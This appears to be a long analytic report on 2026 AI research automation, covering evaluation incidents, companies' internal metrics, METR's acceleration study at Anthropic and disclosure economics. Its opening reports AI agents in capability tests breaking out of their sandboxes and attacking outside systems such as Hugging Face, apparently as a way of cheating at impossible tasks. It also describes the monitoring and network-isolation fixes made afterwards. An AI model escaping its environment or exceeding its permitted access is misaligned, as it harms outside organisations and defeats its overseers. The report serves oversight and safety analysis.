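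Leaving the usual safeguards on would make these tests safer, but evaluators might underestimate what the model can do without them. Limiting how long agents can reason has the same drawback. Monitoring avoids much of this trade-off because it can leave the model's abilities intact. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face.

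That estimate was made in hindsight, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings. For the most severe alerts, the company now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The companies also needed stronger barriers between their tests and the internet. OpenAI had checked its test environment, but agents found previously unknown flaws in it. Anthropic's models could use an open connection, which a more careful check might have found. OpenAI has since added separate layers of network protection, so a single flaw should not let an agent escape. Anthropic wants test environments, including those of outside partners, to meet the same security standards as other systems its models use. Embedding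 evaluators inside a developer would avoid sending models to a partner's systems, but the Hugging Face attack began on OpenAI's own systems.

Better-designed tests could make models less likely to cheat. Anthropic thinks its models might never have used the internet if their instructions had clearly stated which systems they could attack. OpenAI is training its models to ask for help or stop when a task is impossible. Evaluators could also remove such tasks from their tests, although it can be hard to tell an impossible task from one that no model can do yet.

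### How common are such incidents?

These cases show that serious incidents can happen before release, but not how often. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* likewise says that the two disclosures in July "do not establish an industry pattern". Outsiders know of most of these cases only because the companies reported them, and a company that hasn't disclosed any incidents may be safer or may not have looked for them.

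Anthropic's review comes closest to giving a rate. It found breaches in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, so about four would be expected in 100,000 similar runs. But four of the six involved the same target and the same coincidence of names, so the rate depends heavily on how those tests were set up and would be a poor guide to other tests or to everyday internal use.

Victims can't be relied on to reveal the incidents that companies miss or don't disclose. Hugging Face noticed the attack on it, but the Australian government and the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach did not notice theirs. Any estimate of the total therefore depends on the share of incidents that companies found and disclosed. If that share was one in ten, there were ten times as many incidents as the few now known.

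Estimating the true number of incidents would require a systematic search of companies' records. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to be able to run automated searches over training data to find out how often similar incidents occurred. It also wants them to be able to read complete transcripts, access the models and interview staff.

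## 2026: developers' own measures of AI's share in research

Companies' internal records are also the best evidence of how much of their research AI now does. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began publishing figures from these records. Such figures could help outsiders notice that research is speeding up inside a company before the results reach the public. But the companies choose what to count, and most of the figures can rise even if the models become no more capable. In January, Toner and colleagues had written that the available evidence depended almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

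### Anthropic's code and its speed test

In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that, as of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that staff merged into the company's codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines that go into production and works out which of them Claude wrote. The share depends partly on what counts as code. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

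AI's share of code can rise without AI replacing human work, because the total can grow. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of it, the other 20% was still 1.6 times the entire 2024 daily amount. Some of that 20% was automatically generated or was Claude's work that Anthropic had failed to attribute, but people could still have been writing as much code as before.

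Claude also does jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April it made more than 800 fixes to reduce one class of errors, work that the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Such work raises Claude's share of the code whether or not it speeds up development of the next model. Anthropic thinks the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

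Anthropic has each model it releases speed up a program that trains a small AI model. The new version must pass the same correctness checks as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast by April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Because the task stays the same, this measure is better for comparing models than the share of code. But the result depends on how inefficient the original program was. AI models gained little in METR's NanoGPT experiment, which started from a heavily optimised program. Anthropic warns against reading the result as a speed-up in real training. A model could also score higher because it had more time or because its training data included similar solutions.

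Anthropic also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real work sessions when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the tested model's idea was better than the researcher's. The judge preferred Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' ideas only about 20% of the time. Mythos Preview's 64% is therefore not evidence that it has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers, but the increase from Opus 4.5 suggests that models are improving.

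### The index behind the 26%

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. Its scale, from Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises (Mint, *AI's role in building AI surging?*). Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did not reach AL5 in any area.

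Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 542 categories at different levels of detail, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation.

The index can jump because it counts work above a cut-off. In August, more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or higher, so at least 64% was at AL3, one step below "leads". A modest improvement in the agents, or slightly more generous ratings, could move much of this work above the cut-off. For the same reason, the rise from under 1% to 26% does not mean that Claude's contribution grew 26-fold in six months.

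Because the index uses Claude to rate Claude, it could also change if Anthropic replaced the rating model with a newer one, even if the work stayed the same. Anthropic could test for this by re-rating old records with the new model and by having people outside the company rate a random sample. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company plans to bring in independent evaluators to monitor its key metrics.

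### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", a goal it had set the previous autumn. It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so a system that completed such tasks only occasionally might qualify.

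OpenAI also published more informative figures on how well its agents work. An AI classifier examined sessions from its research staff, estimated how long a person would have needed for each task and judged whether the agent had succeeded. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. OpenAI left out sessions with an uncertain outcome, which would make the success rates too high if failures were harder to recognise than successes.

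A second *Research acceleration* report, in November, gave success rates for agents working on their own:

| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in the tasks that staff delegate. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. If staff gave them equal numbers of each, the overall success rate would be 52%. If monitoring grew to three-quarters of the tasks, the rate would rise to about 66% without any improvement in the agents. Changes in tasks can also lower the rate, because staff who trust their agents more may give them harder work.

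Figures on usage are even easier to inflate. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. An agent that watches a training run overnight adds as much to this total as one that spends the night on a difficult problem. The median researcher's daily use, at the prices customers pay, rose from just over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. This figure would also rise if staff ran more copies of an agent on the same task or switched to a more expensive model.

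OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If 60% of a team can do as much with the agents as the whole team can without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in a March poll, but they were comparing their output with what they could do without any AI, while OpenAI's staff were asked about giving up colleagues, who also contribute ideas and judgement. Anthropic thinks its figure is somewhat too high, partly because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

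The most revealing question may have been who came up with the main ideas behind recent models. Researchers working on pretraining credited people with all the main ideas for GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited Codex with key insights. Researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. These are a few people's recollections, but AI contributing more of the main ideas would matter more to the feedback loop than further growth in the amount of code.

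### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

Outsiders have had few chances to check such claims. In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR reviewed the argument and concluded on 8 May that it would likely disagree if it had to rely only on the report's evidence.

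Much of METR's criticism was about a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and noted that people find it hard to judge such things accurately. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

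METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release. Its evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do the research in key fields, and there were no public reports of the model automating any of them. This was reasonable evidence about a model that had been on sale for about three months, but it would not have been available for an internal model, which the public could not have used or reported on.

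### Two research questions without an answer key

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested directly whether agents could do a researcher's whole job. They gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data meets data unlike its training data. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and more money for experiments. The original papers' authors then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

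Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering themselves, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashed machines. Most collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on technical errors. But the agents tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them too soon and settled for weak negative results. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Their own AI reviewers repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

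Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The team repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex and saw nearly all the same failures. Neither model remained its developer's best for long, so the result may already be out of date for internal models.

Agents do much better when they can score their own progress. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April, Claude agents had to find ways for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, although the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Kirgis and colleagues do not know how much of the work at leading companies agents can score in this way, and how much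 is open-ended. The two rejections become less reassuring as the share that agents can score increases.

### Real tasks and benchmark tasks

In November, the writer Ramez Naam used the companies' data in *The Real World vs the Graphs* to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do in practice. He found that the length of task OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time was about 16 minutes, after he adjusted the figure upwards to allow for vague requests and faulty tools. The figure was about 9 minutes at Google, which had published similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Estimates from benchmark scores were roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long. Naam also found that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on benchmarks implied.

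Forecasters had expected part of this gap. As Naam acknowledges, METR measures its tasks by how long they take a generally skilled programmer, and an expert who knows the project might need only a tenth of the time. After adjusting for that, gaps of about three and four times would remain. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, had also warned that real tasks might be harder than benchmark tasks.

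Choosing an 80% success rate also makes a large difference. OpenAI's October results suggest that its agents could complete half of tasks that take a person about two hours, roughly eight times Naam's 16 minutes. Growth also looks faster at lower success rates. Agents completed a larger share of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than of two-to-four-hour tasks in March, so the length of task they could handle at those success rates more than doubled in seven months. Interpolating between the four published rates suggests that it roughly quadrupled, close to the benchmark trend, although a change in the mix of tasks could explain some of the rise.

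Naam's comparison is therefore good evidence that a time horizon overstates how much work a company can hand to agents without checking it. It is weaker evidence that progress inside companies is slow, because agents that often fail can still speed up research if staff can quickly spot a failure and try again.

### How early each measure could give a warning

The earliest warnings could come from tests that need only the model. Anthropic could run its speed test or its test of research judgement on a checkpoint before any staff used it, but it has tied the speed test to releases. The method Kirgis and colleagues used would also work on internal models, and AI companies have plenty of unpublished research questions. But the method is slow, because each question takes an agent days and an expert must review the answer.

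Success rates on real work take longer to measure, because staff must first use the model for a while. A company could still publish them before release if it reported monthly. OpenAI's report of 6 September covered success rates only up to July, so its newest figures were about five weeks old. For some recent models, only about six weeks passed between wide internal use and release.

Claude's share of merged code and the amount staff spend on agents reflect habits that take time to change. The share of code is also close to its maximum, so it could barely rise during the period that matters most. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest signal of acceleration. That signal would come late, because research must speed up before it can produce the better models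 that raise the scores. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only slightly faster than Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. Anthropic's version, the AECI, became the main evidence in a dispute over whether the company's research had already accelerated.

None of these measures allows a fair comparison between companies. By Anthropic's count, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended problems in May, while OpenAI's agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October. But Anthropic grouped tasks by how open-ended they were and OpenAI by how long they would take a person, each company used its own AI judge, and their staff chose different tasks to delegate. Both companies have started to borrow tools from Epoch. Anthropic uses Epoch's automation scale, and OpenAI uses Epoch's list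 of research activities. A fair comparison would also require a shared set of tasks and the same judge.

Some company documents omit automation. In July, OpenAI advertised that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped train a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, but Kirgis and colleagues found no mention of this in the 81-page system card.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes to capital, such as computing power, instead of people. Spending is easier to compare between companies than lines of code, and an auditor could check it against the accounts. But the capital share would also rise if chips became more expensive, so interpreting it would also require a measure of what the models can do.

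## August to November 2026: METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before and how much of any speed-up came from AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that the pace had probably doubled in about a year and that AI was probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can examine little of the case in detail beyond the AECI, a series of benchmark scores.

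### How the AECI works

No single benchmark can track a developer for several years, because early models fail almost all of its tasks and later ones complete almost all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Anthropic based the AECI, therefore links many benchmarks together. Epoch's method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assumes that

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

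where a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the scores at once. If a is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit better scores 73%, and a model four units better scores 98%. Beyond that point the benchmark can hardly register further gains, and the index has to rely on harder ones. The zero point is arbitrary, so only the differences between models' scores mean anything.

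The two versions of the index contain different tests. Todd could not get a clear explanation of the difference, but his best guess is that Anthropic's has more programming and agent tasks, while Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top of the scale.

To measure an acceleration, researchers fit one straight line to the scores before a cutoff date and another to the scores after it. The speed-up is the slope of the second line divided by the slope of the first. If only one or two models come after the cutoff, the result depends heavily on the date chosen. In April 2026, estimates based on Claude Mythos Preview put the speed-up at 1.86 times or 4.28 times, depending on the cutoff.

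The range was so wide because the estimate depends on when the pace changed, as a simplified calculation shows. Anthropic reported that its best models had gained about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that trend. If the pace changed when Opus 4.6 came out, two months before Mythos Preview, the old trend would have added 2.3 points in that time, but Anthropic's models gained 8.1, or 3.6 times as many. If the pace changed six months before Mythos Preview, the old trend would have added 6.8 points, and the models gained 12.6, or 1.9 times as many.

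Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* used the later starting point and converted the jump into METR's time horizon. Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, and the conversion gave Mythos Preview one of 87 hours. The conversion assumes that the earlier relationship between the index and the time horizon held during an unusually large jump.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used a stricter test for a bend. It fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributed to reasoning models. In April, however, Mythos Preview was the only Anthropic model well above the company's old trend, so there were no later models on which to test a new trend.

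### What METR could see

By the autumn, METR had much more data. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided. METR received benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and the amounts agents had spent on them. It also received figures on training compute, the efficiency of pretraining and reinforcement learning, and spending on AI agents, as well as staff surveys, headcounts and forecasts for a future model.

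METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, covering a wide range of topics agreed in advance but excluding the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic declined to provide information it considered too sensitive. Two Anthropic researchers, who METR believed knew the most at the company about measuring acceleration, met frequently with METR's team and helped with the analysis.

The project used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

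*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to use the unreleased models and had no access to them. METR therefore relied on test scores that Anthropic had produced. The sample tasks and spending records would have helped METR notice if newer models had scored higher only because Anthropic spent more on running them, but METR could not repeat the tests itself.

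### The estimate of 1.9

METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic had made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. 80,000 Hours nevertheless reports that METR got around two in almost every version of the analysis, including those that used other statistical methods or left out certain models.

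METR's overall judgement drew on interviews and internal data as well as the AECI. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic's models were probably getting better at clearly defined tasks at about double the earlier pace, which it measured between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true rate were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most METR staff on the project held this view, but some disagreed.

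### What three unreleased models added

The estimate of 1.9 depends partly on three models that the public had never used. METR's report codenames them Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. 80,000 Hours describes all three as better than any model the public had seen.

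METR needed a substitute for a release date to put these models on the same timeline as public ones. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful dates in the study is the day a model became available to most of Anthropic's employees. Researchers who used only release dates would leave out models that a company never releases and would date the others too late.

Estimates based only on public models were lower. Mowshowitz notes that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an estimated speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The later card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR said its figure was higher because it included new, unreleased models.

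The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the confidence interval. The three models matter more for distinguishing a permanently faster pace from a single jump. Someone who saw only the public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a step up and that Anthropic had then gone back to its old pace. The old trend of 13.6 points a year can show how far apart the two explanations are:

| Explanation | Points above the old trend, April 2026 | Points above the old trend, October 2026 |
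|---|---|---|
| A single jump of 5.8 points with Mythos Preview | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Growth 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 | 6.1 | 12.2 |

In April, the two explanations predicted almost the same score. By October, their predictions differed by more than 6 points, but most of the models whose scores could distinguish between them were still internal to Anthropic. These figures are only illustrative, because METR's version of the index may use a different scale from the one Anthropic used in the spring.

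### How much of the speed-up came from AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused Anthropic's acceleration. Its best guess was that about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026 came from the use of AI. It called this estimate very uncertain, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure.

If Anthropic was progressing at twice its old pace and AI accounted for 80% of the increase, the company would have progressed at 1.2 times its old pace without AI. AI would therefore have sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

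The timing partly fits this explanation. 80,000 Hours notes that the faster growth seems to have begun around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. But METR thought that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025, so the start of the acceleration is weak evidence that AI caused it. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. 80,000 Hours reports that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

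METR's interviews with staff suggest how AI might have sustained the acceleration. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program. Another said staff found promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked. Staff said AI had so far contributed mainly by helping people do research, and less by doing research on its own. They also described early signs of AI working more autonomously in several parts of model training.

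Employees' estimates of their own productivity were much higher. In October, staff voting by emoji in informal Slack polls reported that Anthropic's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because the answers took little effort and speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company to the same degree.

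An average of 12 would still be compatible with a doubling of overall progress. Suppose AI speeds up one part of the work needed for a better model by a factor of 12 and does not affect the rest. Overall progress doubles if that part took about 55% of the time before. The remaining 45%, such as waiting for training runs, then takes nine-tenths of the new total. Even if AI did its part instantly, progress would be only about 2.2 times as fast as before.

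In April, when Anthropic's staff claimed a fourfold gain, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned such self-reports. It interpreted the claim literally, as meaning that AI was as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking. The author considered this very unlikely. A 12-fold gain, interpreted the same way, would be even harder to reconcile with METR's estimate of overall progress.

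METR also looked for bottlenecks and saw no evidence that a shortage of algorithmic ideas, data, or compute for training or experiments would seriously hold Anthropic back in the next 12 months. This could be one of the study's most important findings, because economists have disagreed about whether a fixed supply of chips would stall automated research. But METR changed its mind several times as it got more information, and it was not confident in its final view. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic also redacted the analysis behind that view.

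### Was Mythos a one-off gain?

The philosopher Toby Ord offered the strongest criticism that 80,000 Hours had seen. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier Claude models, and larger runs usually bring a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord concluded that the scores showed progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's figures from the spring make this plausible. At 1.9 times the old pace, a year's progress would be about 25.8 points. If Mythos Preview's entire 5.8-point lead over the old trend came from its size, 20 points would remain, or about 1.5 times the old pace. Claude Opus 4.7, a less capable model that Anthropic released later, scored only about one point above the old trend, as one would expect if Anthropic's methods were improving at the usual rate and Mythos Preview benefited from something extra, such as its size.

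METR's finding on compute does not rule out a single jump from one larger training run, because Anthropic's compute could have grown at a steady rate over several years while one model used an unusually large share of it. Scores from several models trained after Mythos are a better test, because a gain from one larger run would not keep growing. METR thought the newer unreleased models made a lasting change more plausible than a single jump, but those models covered only a few months.

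Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that METR had not relied mainly on the test scores, which were prominent in the public report because Anthropic had redacted so much of the rest. METR did write that the redacted evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. Shlegeris's reply reasonably defends METR's judgement, but it gives outsiders no new evidence against Ord's figure.

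Ord's criticism is also compatible with much of METR's conclusion, since 1.4 is within the range that METR said would not surprise it. At that pace, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 17 months.

### Comparison with rivals

METR also got 1.4 in a separate analysis that included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggested two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores might understate its progress at the time, which would make the later rise look too steep. Alternatively, Anthropic's models might be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

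If Anthropic started slowly and then caught up, part of its acceleration came from adopting methods that others had already found. The acceleration would then be weaker evidence of AI improving AI, because a company can catch up without any feedback loop. OpenAI's internal version of the index also gives some reason to doubt that explanation. OpenAI's staff use AI agents heavily too, so one might expect a similar acceleration, but its index rose only slightly faster than Epoch's long-run trend. However, the companies' indexes may contain different tests, and nobody has publicly compared both companies' internal models on a single scale.

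Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, tried to check METR's result with public data. 80,000 Hours reports that he expected to cast doubt on it but ended up convinced. This suggests that the result does not depend entirely on Anthropic's private scores. But public benchmark results do not show how a company improved its models, so his check cannot confirm the 80% that METR attributed to AI.

### Easily graded tasks

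All these estimates cover tasks with answers that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's caution that the acceleration might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define. Developers can use automatic grading in training as well as in tests, so one would expect the abilities it measures to improve fastest.

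This matters for the feedback loop because much research work is hard to grade, including the open-ended questions that agents had handled poorly earlier in the year.

The index can also understate progress. METR found that models' scores in mathematics had not accelerated much, although AI had begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades. A benchmark of problems with known answers cannot show when a model starts to solve problems nobody has solved. METR listed this among the reasons it might have underestimated the acceleration, along with signs that some growth rates had recently risen further.

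### How far ahead are the internal models?

Index points make it possible to express the gap between internal and public models as time. Suppose a company's best internal model is on average 5 points ahead of its best public one:

5 ÷ 15.5 = 0.32 years, or about four months

5 ÷ 29 = 0.17 years, or about two months

The first rate, 15.5 points a year, is close to the pace before the acceleration, and the second is nearly twice as fast. A 5-point lead would have taken about four months to build up at the old pace but takes about two at the new one. The faster pace is worse for anyone preparing for the next public model, because they have about half as long to prepare for the same increase in ability.

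This is only arithmetic, and the result depends on the version of the index. At Anthropic's earlier rate of 13.6 points a year, for instance, a 5-point gap would be about 4.4 months. A gap on Epoch's index should not be divided by a rate on Anthropic's until someone has checked that a point means the same on both.

Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July and still had not released it when METR published its report on 5 November, more than 13 weeks later. By then Anthropic had also finished two newer models. If a test had been timed to the release of any of these models, staff would already have had months to use Model 2 to build its successors.

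### What the redactions hide

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster.

Readers therefore cannot check how METR arrived at its figure of 80%, why it saw no serious bottlenecks, or how strongly the private data supported an overall doubling. They also cannot look for explanations that METR missed. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. It acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

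There is some reason to trust that judgement. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it was probably not looking for evidence to support a view it already held. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, said after reading the report that he had been seriously wrong. But he changed his mind partly in response to METR's judgement, so his new view does not independently confirm it.

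Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace in the coming weeks, including where it stood against that policy. This analysis could give readers more data but could not replace outside scrutiny of the redacted material.

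### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. 80,000 Hours describes it as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to have security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers, and to be monitoring everything in its AI development.

Anthropic estimated in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version. Brinsa reports that its central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

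The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out how close that estimate was to the threshold. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In a separate review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. That opinion became public on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it referred to.

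Part of the difficulty is the choice of comparison. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes the August estimate as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. METR's headline figure compares Anthropic's progress with its own past, so it also includes the effects of hiring and anything else that changed. If progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic is progressing only about 1.7 times as fast as it would without AI. If AI's share of the increase stayed at 80%, METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3 would correspond to roughly 1.2 to 2.1 times the pace without AI.

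The threshold is also too precise for the available measurements. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the interval stayed in the same proportion to the central estimate, waiting until the whole interval was above 2 would mean Anthropic acted at an estimate of about 2.5. Acting as soon as the upper end passed 2 would mean acting at about 1.4. The second rule would cause more false alarms, but it suits an early-warning threshold better because new security measures take time to build.

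Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its filings for the sale soon went further than the August report. In early November, the company wrote that it might be about to meet the threshold. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic stated in a later filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. Anthropic did not say in that filing how it would respond, only that it was evaluating the implications.

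## Autumn 2026: reasons to disclose or conceal internal advances

On 2 November, Anthropic volunteered in a share filing that it might soon cross its own threshold for acceleration, yet it removed most of METR's best evidence from the report published three days later. Economists have long studied when companies disclose or withhold what they know.

### Why silence usually looks bad

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers that, under certain conditions, a company gains nothing by withholding information about the quality of its product. Suppose sellers know how good their products are and can prove it to buyers for free. If no seller disclosed anything, buyers would pay each of them for average quality. Sellers with better products would then disclose to get a higher price. Buyers would conclude that the remaining sellers were below average and pay them less,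 so the best of those would disclose too. This would continue until only the sellers with the worst products had no reason to disclose, and buyers would assume that any seller who stayed silent was one of them.

This result holds only if disclosure costs nothing, buyers can verify it, and they know the seller has the information. Robert Verrecchia (1983) showed that when disclosure is costly, for example because it helps competitors, companies disclose only news good enough to justify the cost. Ronald Dye (1985) showed that a company can hide bad news when investors are unsure whether it has any news.

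Internal AI models usually fail all three conditions. Details about them could help a rival, outsiders can rarely test the models, and the public may not know they exist.

### How the most capable companies could hide among the weak

To illustrate the effect of these costs with invented numbers, suppose AI companies' capabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each company can prove its level or stay silent, but cannot lie. Investors value a company at the capability they believe it has, and disclosure costs the company 10.

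If every company below some level t stays silent, investors value the silent ones at their average, t/2. A company exactly at t does equally well either way, so

t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20

Only companies below 20 stay silent, so an outsider who worries about the most capable companies can safely ignore the silent ones.

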